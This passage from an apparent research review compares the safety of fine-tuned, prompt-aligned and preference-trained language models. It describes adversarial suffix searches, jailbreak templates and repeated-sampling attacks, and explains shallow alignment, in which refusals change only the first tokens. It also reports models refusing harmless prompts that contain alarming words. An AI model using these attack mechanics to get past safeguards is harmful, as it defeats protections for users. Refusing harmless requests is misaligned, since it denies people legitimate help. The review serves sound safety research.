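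Several differences between the studies could explain why LIMA looked safe in one and unsafe in the other. The most basic is sample size. With four failures in ten malicious prompts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 17% to 69%. Lima-7B's average of 63% falls inside that range, so the results on malicious requests may not conflict. Meade and colleagues used more than 400 requests, so their estimate is far more precise.

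Model size probably matters too. The 7B version of Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, gave harmful answers to 12.02% of Meade and colleagues' requests, compared with 2.80% for the 13B version. For Guanaco, another fine-tuned family, the rate fell from 12.07% to 7.99%. In the URIAL results, larger base models also benefited more from the same safety example. Zhou and colleagues noted that a 7B model trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples. None of these studies directly tested how size affects LIMA's safety. Huang and colleagues trained LIMA versions of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, but they evaluated them on knowledge, tool use, dialogue and instruction following.

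Lima-7B also trained for three passes through the data, while Zhou and colleagues chose their final model by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. Three passes may be too few for 13 refusals to have much effect.

The choice of judge is the weakest of these explanations. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, which sometimes flags harmless answers. But it flagged none of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the same requests, and the error rates found for such classifiers on ordinary test sets are all far below 63%.

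A prompt may make a small model safer than a thousand training examples do. The evidence is a rough comparison on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that appears in both studies, which used different judges. Lima-7B answered 65% of the requests harmfully. Llama-2-7B with URIAL lost 142 points, and even if it lost all of them on these requests, at most 47 of its answers could have scored 1 or 2. One reason for the difference may be that one of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, compared with only 13 of LIMA's 1,000.

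Lima-7B also had a system message with an instruction to be safe, in both training and testing. That instruction was relevant to almost none of its training examples, so the model may have learned to ignore it.

### Adding a few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding more safety examples. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of them with 20,000 general-purpose examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers generated by a language model. They then fine-tuned LLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 billion), another open model, on the combined data. The safety requests came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, most of which were refusals.

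Without any safety examples in its training data, the 7B LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions, according to a manual review by Bianchi and colleagues. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the average harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered it substantially. Bianchi and colleagues put the useful amount at about 3% of the training data.

Adding safety data barely changed performance on other tasks. On a benchmark of yes-or-no reading questions, the 7B model got 77.16% right without safety data and 77.09% with 2,000 safety examples. The share of comparisons its answers won against an older OpenAI model's rose from 30% to 33%.

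These results suggest that LIMA had too few refusals. The number of refusals seems to matter more than their share of the data, since 100 in 20,000 measurably reduced harm despite being a smaller proportion than LIMA's 13 in 1,000. However, those 100 refusals did not make the model safe.

How well the safety training worked also depended on the form of the request. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models with safety examples written as questions (how does one do this harmful thing?) and others with examples written as instructions (write a guide to doing it). The models whose safety examples were all questions complied more often when the harmful request was an instruction. In a related test, even the model trained without safety data usually rejected a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would still write an argument for the same claim when told to. Neither test used deceptive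 prompts. If changing a question to an instruction can weaken a refusal, low harmfulness rates on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

### Refusing harmless requests

Training on too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. To test for this, Bianchi and colleagues used 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a suite designed to catch models that refuse because of a word. Some prompts use a word with two meanings, as in asking where one can shoot a photo. Others use figures of speech like killing time, or ask about harming a legitimate target, such as weeds in a garden. The rest ask about discrimination that makes no sense, for example against black olives.

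The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of these prompts. In blind side-by-side comparisons, the researchers often preferred answers from the model with no safety training, because the safer models tended to refuse. On the unsafe requests, they preferred the safer models' answers.

A model can learn to refuse requests because they contain alarming words, and refusal examples alone would not correct this. Nearly all the requests in Alpaca are harmless, but few sound dangerous, so they do not teach the difference between killing a weed and killing a person. This is a weakness of the data and not necessarily of supervised fine-tuning, since a dataset could include helpful answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words.

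Preference-trained models can also misjudge harmless requests, as when Llama-2-70B-Chat refused to help with a murder mystery. URIAL's system message made the smaller models slightly less helpful. But these studies do not report refusals of harmless requests on a common test for any of the three alignment methods, so they provide no basis for ranking the methods on this.

### Fine-tuned and preference-trained models compared

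Meade and colleagues provide the broadest comparison without an attack. The figures below are averages over the same five sets of requests, all scored by Llama Guard. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates on any one set.

| Model | Alignment data or method | Average harmfulness rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preference training | 0.00% | 0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.20% | 0–1% |
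| Starling-7B-beta | Preference training | 1.02% | 0–3% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Alpaca plus 2,000 safety examples | 2.10% | 0–4% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Examples that a base model wrote from human guidelines | 4.81% | 0–10% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with ChatGPT | 12.02% | 3–35% |
| Koala-7B | Answers from larger aligned models | 20.41% | 9–32% |
| Lima-7B | LIMA's 1,000 examples | 63.23% | 36–76% |

Supervised fine-tuning can match preference training on this test. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned base Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the resulting model, DistilLlama2-7B, was safer than the preference-trained Starling-7B-beta. So a model can learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests by imitation, without preference training of its own, although the model it imitated had already been through that training.

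Some weak spots do not show in the averages. Vicuna-7B's rate was 9% or lower on four of the sets but 35% on MaliciousInstruct. Its developers did not design its training data for safety, and any refusals it learned came from ChatGPT's replies in that data, so it is not surprising that it handles some kinds of harmful requests better than others.

Some of Saferpaca-7B's safety may come from excessive caution, since its harmfulness rate of 2.10% does not measure how many harmless requests it refuses. Meade and colleagues trained it on the version of Bianchi and colleagues' data with all 2,000 safety examples, and the original LLaMA model trained on that mixture mishandled more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts. Saferpaca-7B might do better, because it starts from Llama 2 and its training differed in other respects.

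The claim that fine-tuned models look nearly as safe as preference-trained ones on plain requests also needs qualifying, because it rests on larger datasets with far more refusals. Saferpaca-7B had about 22,000 training examples, and Vicuna-7B learned from a large collection of conversations. Lima-7B is the only model in the table clearly fine-tuned on a small dataset, of a thousand or so examples, and it is by far the least safe.

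### How much a base model already refuses

URIAL and small-data fine-tuning both depend on what the base model can already do, so it matters whether the base model can already refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which located refusal in the internal activity of chat models, states that base models do not refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) contradicts this, reporting a 48% refusal rate.

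The format of the prompt could account for much of this disagreement. Before a base model can refuse a request, it has to treat the text as something to reply to. Its refusal rate is therefore a product:

P(refusal) = P(reply) × P(decline, given a reply).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses in half of its replies. If it replies to a bare request only 20% of the time, and otherwise writes more questions or rambles, its refusal rate is 10%, and a researcher would reasonably report that it does not refuse. Putting the same request in a transcript that gets a reply 95% of the time raises the refusal rate to about 48%.

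The format can also change the second factor, because it suggests what kind of document the model is continuing. A page of questions and answers normally includes the answers, whereas a conversation with a careful assistant sometimes contains a refusal, especially in web text written since ChatGPT's release.

Huang and colleagues found that such effects can be large. When they added only the query and answer labels, Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score rose from 1.61 to 2.68, but its safety score fell from 2.12 to 1.47. Most likely, the labels got the model to answer, and many of its answers to harmful requests were harmful. Adding the system message raised the safety score to 3.19, with no examples and no change to the weights.

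The base model's low scores may reflect useless answers as well as harmful ones, so they can't be treated as harmfulness rates. In one odd case, Llama-2-70B with the system message but no labels or examples gave no usable reply to 161 of 200 requests. Since 100 of the 200 requests were from the safety set, at least 61 harmful requests must have received an empty reply. GPT-4o, the judge, evidently marked down these empty replies even for safety, because the average safety score was 1.55, which is possible only if they averaged below 2.

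Bianchi and colleagues' hand count is easier to interpret. LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions after fine-tuning on 20,000 general examples. *Base LLMs refuse too* found refusals in the same base model before any such training. If both results hold, ordinary training in following instructions can largely override a base model's tendency to refuse. This training makes the model almost certain to reply and shows it thousands of replies that comply with the request.

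The tendency to refuse is easy to bring out in the largest model, however. Llama-2-70B scored 4.43 for safety with only labels and a system message. No example had shown it how to refuse, so it must have learned to do so in pretraining.

The choice of baseline also affects how large an alignment method's improvement appears. Lin and colleagues measured URIAL's improvement from a baseline score of 1.57. They obtained that score with a template of labels similar to the one that lowered safety in Huang and colleagues' tests. If they had used the request alone for the baseline, the improvement would probably have been somewhat smaller, although the model's safety with URIAL would have been the same.

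## Safety under adversarial prompts

Without an attack, neither Llama-2-7B-Chat nor DistilLlama2-7B, which was fine-tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, gave any harmful answers to AdvBench requests. After 100 steps of an automated search for adversarial suffixes, the suffixes still had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they drew harmful answers from DistilLlama2-7B on at least 40% of requests. These results come from Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 preprint and the fullest comparison of fine-tuned and preference-trained models under attack.

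### How the test worked

Meade and colleagues began with 13 open models. Six of them, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had preference training for safety. The other seven were versions of Guanaco, Koala, MPT, OpenChat and Vicuna. The researchers also fine-tuned several models of their own, including DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B.

Their main attack was GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier. It looks for a single suffix that makes a model likely to begin its answer to each of 25 harmful requests by agreeing. The researchers ran three searches of up to 24 hours each for every source, meaning the model or group of models used in the search. They took the 25 requests from a curated part of AdvBench because the full set is repetitive (25 of its instructions mention a bomb). Each model then answered the requests with and without the suffix, in at most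 64 tokens, and Llama Guard labelled the answers.

Their measure is the increase in harmful answers that the suffix causes:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − harmfulness rate without it).

With 25 requests, each one changes the rate by four percentage points, so small differences mean little. ΔASR subtracts the harmful answers that a model gives without an attack, but this can make an unsafe model look robust. Lima-7B already answered 76% of AdvBench requests harmfully, so a suffix could raise its rate by at most 24 points, and a low ΔASR would not show that it resists attacks. The comparison is informative for models that refuse plain requests.

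For the journal version, the researchers checked Llama Guard against 256 answers they labelled by hand and got a kappa of 0.72, which is reasonable agreement. Errors on that scale could hardly produce a gap between zero and 40 points. The 64-token limit is a bigger worry because it cuts off anything a model would have written after about the first fifty words.

### Fine-tuned models fail sooner and more often

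ΔASR rose about as fast for Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B and Vicuna-7B as for DistilLlama2-7B. For all of them, it was high within the first few steps of the search and reached at least 40 points by step 100. It was still zero at that point for Starling-7B-beta and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Longer searches sometimes broke the preference-trained models, but the results were very uneven. Against Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average gain was four percentage points. Two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests. Searches in the study averaged about 1,730 steps, so too little searching is unlikely to explain the small gain.

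An attacker without access to a model's weights can still try adversarial suffixes found on other models. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco models had almost no effect on any of the six preference-trained models. Suffixes did not transfer even between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, in either direction. Meade and colleagues then tried suffixes from 21 sources and recorded the most successful source for each target. Even suffixes from the best source almost never worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, while Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B were often vulnerable.

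On fine-tuned models, a suffix that works for a few requests tends to work for many others. The researchers tested this on four fine-tuned models, using requests that had not been part of the search for the suffix. The gain from adding the suffix was larger on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. It was also substantial for hate speech, controversial topics and the crimes in MaliciousInstruct, although none of the original requests came from those sets. The gain was smaller on Q-Harm, perhaps partly because that set includes harmless questions.

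This breadth suggests that the suffixes interfere with refusal in general rather than with what a model has learned about a particular topic. It also reduces the effort an attack takes, since a suffix found in one search can be reused for many requests. However, the test requests were all similar in length and style, so the suffixes may be less effective on longer ones.

The preprint used only GCG. The journal version adds two other automated attacks, whose suffixes also transferred poorly, especially to preference-trained models. This is weak evidence that those models resist jailbreaks, because neither attack reached its published strength in these tests, even on Vicuna-7B, an easy target. One attack had an average ASR of 33.3% on that model, compared with a published 95.0%, and the other had 46.7%, compared with 97.7%.

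### Does preference training cause the robustness?

The large gap between the two groups does not establish that preference training makes models robust, because the groups also differ in their data and in how much training they received.

Some of them also have different base models, but that cannot explain the whole gap. DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B are all fragile, even though they start from the same base Llama-2-7B as Llama-2-7B-Chat.

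The training data are harder to rule out as an explanation. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat on a great deal of safety data, including prompts written to make it misbehave. DistilLlama2-7B was trained for one pass on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to ordinary single-turn conversations. It could learn from these answers how the Chat model refuses, but they probably included few examples of how the Chat model handles disguised requests. A model fine-tuned on the Chat model's answers to adversarial prompts might have been much more robust, but none of these experiments tried that.

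Among the published models, Starling comes closest to a before-and-after test of preference training, because its developers built it on OpenChat and then added that training. But OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety, also resisted some adversarial suffixes found on other models. Part of Starling's resistance may therefore come from OpenChat.

The journal version adds a better-controlled comparison, and it goes against the simple conclusion. Meade and colleagues took Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model, and trained it in two ways on the same Anthropic dataset of human preferences. One version had supervised fine-tuning and the other had DPO. For a request x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, DPO minimises

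loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x)] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the starting one, and β sets the strength of the comparison. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO rewards the model for making bad answers less probable relative to good ones, which is one reason to expect more robustness from it.

The DPO version broke as fast as the fine-tuned one, and its final ΔASR was similar. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well. They may be right, and one pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models can't show how DPO would affect larger ones. But the only comparison that held the base model and dataset constant found no benefit from DPO. The journal version therefore names data and scale as possible causes of the robustness and leaves the question to future work.

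OpenAI's GPT-3.5 is another counterexample. Meade and colleagues count it among the preference-trained models, but they found that suffixes from open models transfer to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. Supervised training can also increase resistance to suffixes if it uses the right examples. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 specially constructed safety examples and some ordinary ones, GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Their model had already been through preference training, so this does not show that fine-tuning alone would be enough for a base model.

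Models that have had extensive training also differ widely in how well they resist hand-written jailbreaks. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the AdvBench requests into six well-known jailbreak templates, such as role plays. A safety classifier judged 86.5% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers safe, compared with 35.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 21.7% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. DeepSeek's model was already weak without a jailbreak, at 54.8%, but Qwen2.5's answers had been 94.8% safe. All three are their developers' own chat models, so large-scale training after pretraining evidently does not guarantee robustness.

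Light fine-tuning on refusals of plain requests leaves a 7B model easy to jailbreak, and some heavily trained models are much harder to jailbreak. The content and extent of safety training could explain that difference at least as well as the use of preferences, so the evidence does not support a ranking of training methods.

### How robust is Llama-2-7B-Chat?

Other researchers have jailbroken Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same kind of search, at rates that appear to contradict the claim that it is robust. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported an attack success rate of 88% in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The preprint by Meade and colleagues includes an attempt to repeat that result, but the attempt does not appear in the journal version.

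| Study | How it scored answers | Requests | Which searches count | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 25 used in the search | One suffix | 88% |
| Zou and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 100 new ones | One suffix | 84% |
| Zou and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 100, attacked one at a time | One search per request | 56% |
| Meade and colleagues, repeat | Refusal phrases | 25 used in the search | Best of three | 84.6% |
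| Meade and colleagues, repeat | Refusal phrases | 25 used in the search | Average of three | 50.0% |
| Meade and colleagues, repeat | Refusal phrases | 100 new ones | Best of three | 59.7% |
| Meade and colleagues, repeat | Refusal phrases | 100 new ones | Average of three | 38.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4, worst score only | AdvBench | Average of the best three of ten | 65.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4, worst score only | HEx-PHI | Average of the best three of ten | 36.5% |

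Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat failed searches. In the replication, the best suffix nearly matched the original 88%, but the other two must have averaged about 33%. Reporting the best suffix instead of the average of all three raises the result by 35 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues deliberately made a similar choice to estimate the worst case. Because some searches fail to converge, they ran ten against each model and averaged the best three. At least three of the ten always converged. If each search had an independent 30% chance of success, all the searches would fail 34% of the time (0.7³) for a researcher who ran three, but only about 3% of the time for one who ran ten. Two careful teams could therefore get very different results from the same model just by running different numbers of searches.

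An attacker who has the weights can test each suffix and keep the one that works, so the best result is closer to the real danger than the average is. The average better indicates how much work the attack takes.

The choice of requests matters too. With the same judge and selection of runs, Qi and colleagues got 65.6% on AdvBench but 36.5% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Meade and colleagues used more varied requests in their main experiments, which probably also made the search harder, since a single suffix had to work for all of them.

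Lenient scoring cannot fully explain the high success rates. Phrase matching does inflate them. In one example from the preprint, Starling-7B-beta agreed to a request about stealing from a shop but then gave advice on how to avoid theft, such as making a shopping list. A phrase matcher would probably count that as a successful attack. But Qi and colleagues counted only answers to which GPT-4 gave the worst possible score, and still found a rate of 65.6%. By contrast, the short search in Wan and colleagues' study produced harmful answers to only 4.2% of requests by human count, which suggests that the length of the search matters a good deal.

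Repeated attempts can break Llama-2-7B-Chat even without a suffix. Qi and colleagues sampled answers to each MaliciousInstruct request under dozens of decoding settings and kept the most harmful one, for an ASR of 84.3%. Meade and colleagues took one answer to each of the same 100 requests and found none harmful. Only Meade and colleagues included Llama 2's safety message, but the number of attempts alone could explain most of the difference. With 50 independent attempts per request, a 4% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt would break about 87% of requests. Some of the 84.3% may also be judge error, since each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful.

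These results are compatible if successful suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat exist but are hard to find. When Zou and colleagues used GCG to search for a separate suffix for each request, 44 of 100 searches failed, but one good suffix worked on 84% of new requests. An older, weaker search method succeeded on only 35% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on 98% of those to the fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, the same rate as GCG.

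The preprint's repeat of the experiment supports the same conclusion. On the requests used in the search, the average ASR was 88.5% for Vicuna-7B and 50.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a gap of 38.5 points, but for the best suffix the gap was only 11.6 points. Llama-2-7B-Chat's extra robustness is therefore best understood as an increase in the effort an attack takes. It helps against an attacker with limited time or no access to the weights, but much less against one who can keep searching.

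### In-context alignment under attack

No published study seems to have tested a base model prompted with URIAL, or a similar prompt, against adversarial suffixes or hand-written jailbreaks. URIAL's good safety scores all come from plain requests, so its robustness can only be estimated from indirect evidence, most of which is discouraging.

Part of that evidence comes from the fine-tuned models above, DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B. They were trained and tested with Llama 2's system message, on which URIAL's is based. They had also learned from many more examples than URIAL's three, but suffixes still jailbroke them within 100 steps.

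Wang and colleagues ran the best available test of examples in a defensive prompt, although all their models had already been tuned as assistants. They compared two kinds of system prompt. The role prompt describes the model as a safe assistant, much as URIAL's system message does, while the task prompt describes its task as giving safe answers. They then added three examples, either harmless exchanges or refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to AdvBench requests across the six jailbreak templates.

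| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

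A system prompt alone made every model safer, by as much as 39 points. So prompting can help considerably against familiar jailbreaks, at least in models trained to follow system prompts.

The effect of the examples is less clear. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, and they report average changes of +2.2 and −8.7 points, respectively, for examples of refusals. However, the first average leaves out the reasoning-mode model and the second includes it. When both include all five models, the change for role prompts is −0.9 points, so the benefit disappears, while the change for task prompts is still −8.7. Across all four of their benchmarks, examples of refusals changed safety by an average of −0.9 points with a role prompt and −4.0 with a task prompt, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points in each case.

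Wang and colleagues explain the supposed benefit with a Bayesian account of how models learn from examples. On this account, the model infers from the text so far what kind of assistant is speaking. If there are only two kinds, safe and unsafe, each example i, with request x_i and answer y_i, multiplies the odds:

odds of safe after the examples = odds before × ∏ [ P(y_i | x_i, safe) / P(y_i | x_i, unsafe) ].

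A refusal is much more likely to come from a safe assistant than from an unsafe one, so its likelihood ratio is well above 1, while a correct answer about the capital of France is about equally likely from either, so its ratio is close to 1. On this account, refusals should help much more than harmless exchanges, but in the experiments they sometimes did not. Pangu-Embedded-7B gained 4.3 points from harmless examples and 3.9 from refusals, and Qwen3-8B gained a point from harmless examples and lost almost two from refusals. The account may describe a real effect, but these results do not confirm it.

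In-context alignment could be vulnerable to jailbreaks because URIAL's examples and the user's request are parts of the same text, and a base model has not been trained to give the operator's part more authority. Harmful demonstrations can make the model less likely to refuse through the same in-context learning that URIAL relies on. Only one of URIAL's three examples is a refusal, so that example may be easy to outweigh.

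The small effects in tuned models also can't be assumed to hold for base models. Llama-2-7B-Chat was already 86.5% safe under these jailbreaks, so the examples had little room to improve its safety. A base model with URIAL refuses mostly because of the examples, so their effect under attack could be much larger in either direction.

The test is also fairly easy, because the jailbreak templates were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them to the defensive prompts. Averaging over the templates also hides how well the most effective ones work. Without a defence, Pangu-Embedded-7B gave safe answers 84.3% of the time on average, but only 63.1% under the most effective template. A suffix search against URIAL could look for a string that overcomes the whole defensive prompt.

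Longer conversations are a further concern because an attacker can spread a request over several turns. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and its answers are weaker in the second turn of a conversation than in the first.

These results suggest that a 7B base model with URIAL would probably be about as easy to jailbreak as the lightly fine-tuned models, and perhaps easier. Larger models are harder to predict. With the same prompt, Llama-2-70B was much safer than smaller Llama-2 models on plain requests, but nobody has shown whether it is also safer under attack.

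### Small datasets built for safety

LIMA is a poor test of how much a thousand examples can improve robustness, because so few of its examples concern safety. Saferpaca-7B, trained with 2,000 safety examples, is a better test. It had a low harmfulness rate on plain requests but was still vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. However, its safety examples pair plainly worded harmful requests with refusals, so they may have taught the model which topics to refuse without teaching it to keep refusing when the wording is strange.

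Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may need extra safety training. In more recent tests by Wang and colleagues, switching on the reasoning mode lowered Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers under jailbreaks from 75.6% to 52.0%, and Pangu-Embedded-7B's from 84.3% to 42.1%. Pangu's share fell even without a jailbreak, from 99.8% to 75.0%. The researchers speculate that each reasoning step is another point at which a harmful request can influence the model, but they did not test this.

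STAR-1, a 2025 dataset, contains about 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. It is close to LIMA in size, but all of its examples are about safety, so it is a fairer test of how much a small dataset can teach. It cannot show whether a thousand examples can replace large-scale safety training for a base model, because a reasoning model has already had substantial training after pretraining, and any robustness it gains from STAR-1 may depend on that training. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune a base model on a similar dataset, then attack it and its preference-trained counterpart with the same number of searches for each.

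## Where an aligned model differs from its base, token by token

Many fine-tuned models refuse a plain request but comply once the attacker adds a suffix, so their learned refusal fails when the context changes. Comparing an aligned model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model helps explain this, because it shows where in an answer training changed the model's predictions. Researchers have made this comparison on both ordinary and harmful answers.

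### Rankings on ordinary answers

Lin and colleagues compared how an aligned model and its base rank tokens. They had the aligned model answer a request, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. They call a position unshifted if the base model also ranks that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

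Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of token positions were unshifted between Llama-2-7B and its Chat version, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs, with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the tuned models, gave similar results. The shifted tokens mostly organise the answer or set its tone, and include openings such as "Thank", transitions such as "However" and words used in refusals. In an answer about a dog breed, nearly all the tokens giving the breed's name, weight and length were unshifted.

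The differences also fade as the answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's token ranks on average among the base model's five most likely tokens. The base model's probability for the aligned model's tokens keeps rising and can approach 1 by the end.

This is good evidence for one half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the base model is nearly an assistant already, because at every position the base model is given the aligned model's answer up to that point, and it can be very good at continuing such an answer even if it rarely begins one. If the two models' first choices agreed independently with 77.7% probability at each position, the base model would reproduce the first ten tokens only about 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰), and the real figure is probably lower because disagreements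 cluster at the start.

Only a fifth of the 1,000 requests concern safety, so these averages mostly describe harmless answers. They also come entirely from text that the aligned model generated, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal, so they can't measure how the two models compare partway through a harmful answer.

### Divergence on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues measured exactly that. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training had been undone. They then ran the aligned and base models over the same fixed answers and computed the KL divergence between their predictions at each position k:

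D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ].

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_k is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

A toy vocabulary of two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, illustrates the scale of the divergence. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.54 (with natural logarithms). If one model gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is less than 0.001.

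For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Newer models show a similar decline. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B falls from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5.

Once a harmful answer has started, the aligned model predicts the next words much as the base model does. The aligned models' answers on HEx-PHI fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's tuned version began 96.7% with "I am unable".

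### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They explain why that can be enough by splitting the probability of a harmful answer h into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the answer's first token and "rest" is everything after it. The formula holds for any text, and training can reduce the product by reducing either factor. In the following made-up example, h₁ stands for any compliant opening and "rest" for any harmful continuation.

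| Model | P(compliant opening) | P(harmful rest, given that opening) | P(harmful answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.7 | 0.9 | 63% |
| Shallow alignment | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| Deeper alignment | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.09% |

Both aligned models give a harmful answer to about one plain request in 1,100, so testing with plain requests can't distinguish them. But if anything gets the shallow model past the opening of its answer, it is 90% likely to continue harmfully, compared with less than 1% for the deeper model.

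Several of the jailbreaks described earlier target the first factor. GCG searches make a compliant opening more likely, and drawing many answers to the same request gives an unlikely one more chances to occur. Shallow alignment would explain why both methods can succeed against a model that almost never gives harmful answers to plain requests. It doesn't explain why the GCG searches succeeded so much sooner against DistilLlama2-7B than against Llama-2-7B-Chat, since both models refuse nearly all plain requests. Two shallowly aligned models can differ in how hard it is to shift them from a refusing opening, and the size of the second factor doesn't indicate how hard it is.

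### Why training would stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to explain a crime and then breaks off to refuse. The data therefore include no examples of what to do after a harmful beginning.

In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful beginning and so rarely receives a penalty for continuing one. If one opening in 1,000 were compliant, a run with 100,000 sampled answers would include only about 100 such cases. Early versions of Llama-2-Chat gave many unsafe answers, so compliant openings can only have become this rare as training progressed.

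DPO needs a slightly different argument because its data include harmful answers, as the rejected member of a pair. But its loss depends on the probability of the rejected answer as a whole. Lowering the first token's probability from 0.7 to 0.001 reduces the log-probability of the entire answer by log 700, or about 6.6. The loss improves by the same amount whether the model makes this reduction at the first token or spreads it over a hundred tokens, so the loss does not favour the deeper solution.

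Two later papers argue that training also favours early tokens through the gradient, which determines how far each training example moves the weights. Bach and colleagues attribute this to a token's position. They argue that later tokens depend on longer stretches of context, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive signals from many terms of the loss. Training would then leave the later part of an answer only partly learned, which they call incomplete learning.

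The dilution step is open to doubt. These models are transformers, so the prediction at position 200 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at position 2 and has direct access to all the earlier text. Bach and colleagues define the gradient magnitude for each position, but the main text of their paper contains no measurements of it, and their evidence comes from finished models.

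The evidence from Bach and colleagues consists largely of counts of what they call base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found 45 at the first few positions and 35 from about the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation and formatting. But some such tokens must exist wherever two probability distributions differ, because each distribution sums to 1. The counts are also highest at the start of the answer, where learning is supposed to be most complete. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to a conflict between the two models' preferences and the later ones to weak gradients, so they could have explained a rise in the counts as well as a fall.

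Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, put the cause in the predictability of the text. They start from a property that they call autoregressive consistency: after enough of an answer, the base model is almost certain of the next token. Formally, for any small ε there is a position t_c after which

p_base(next token | request, answer so far) > 1 − ε.

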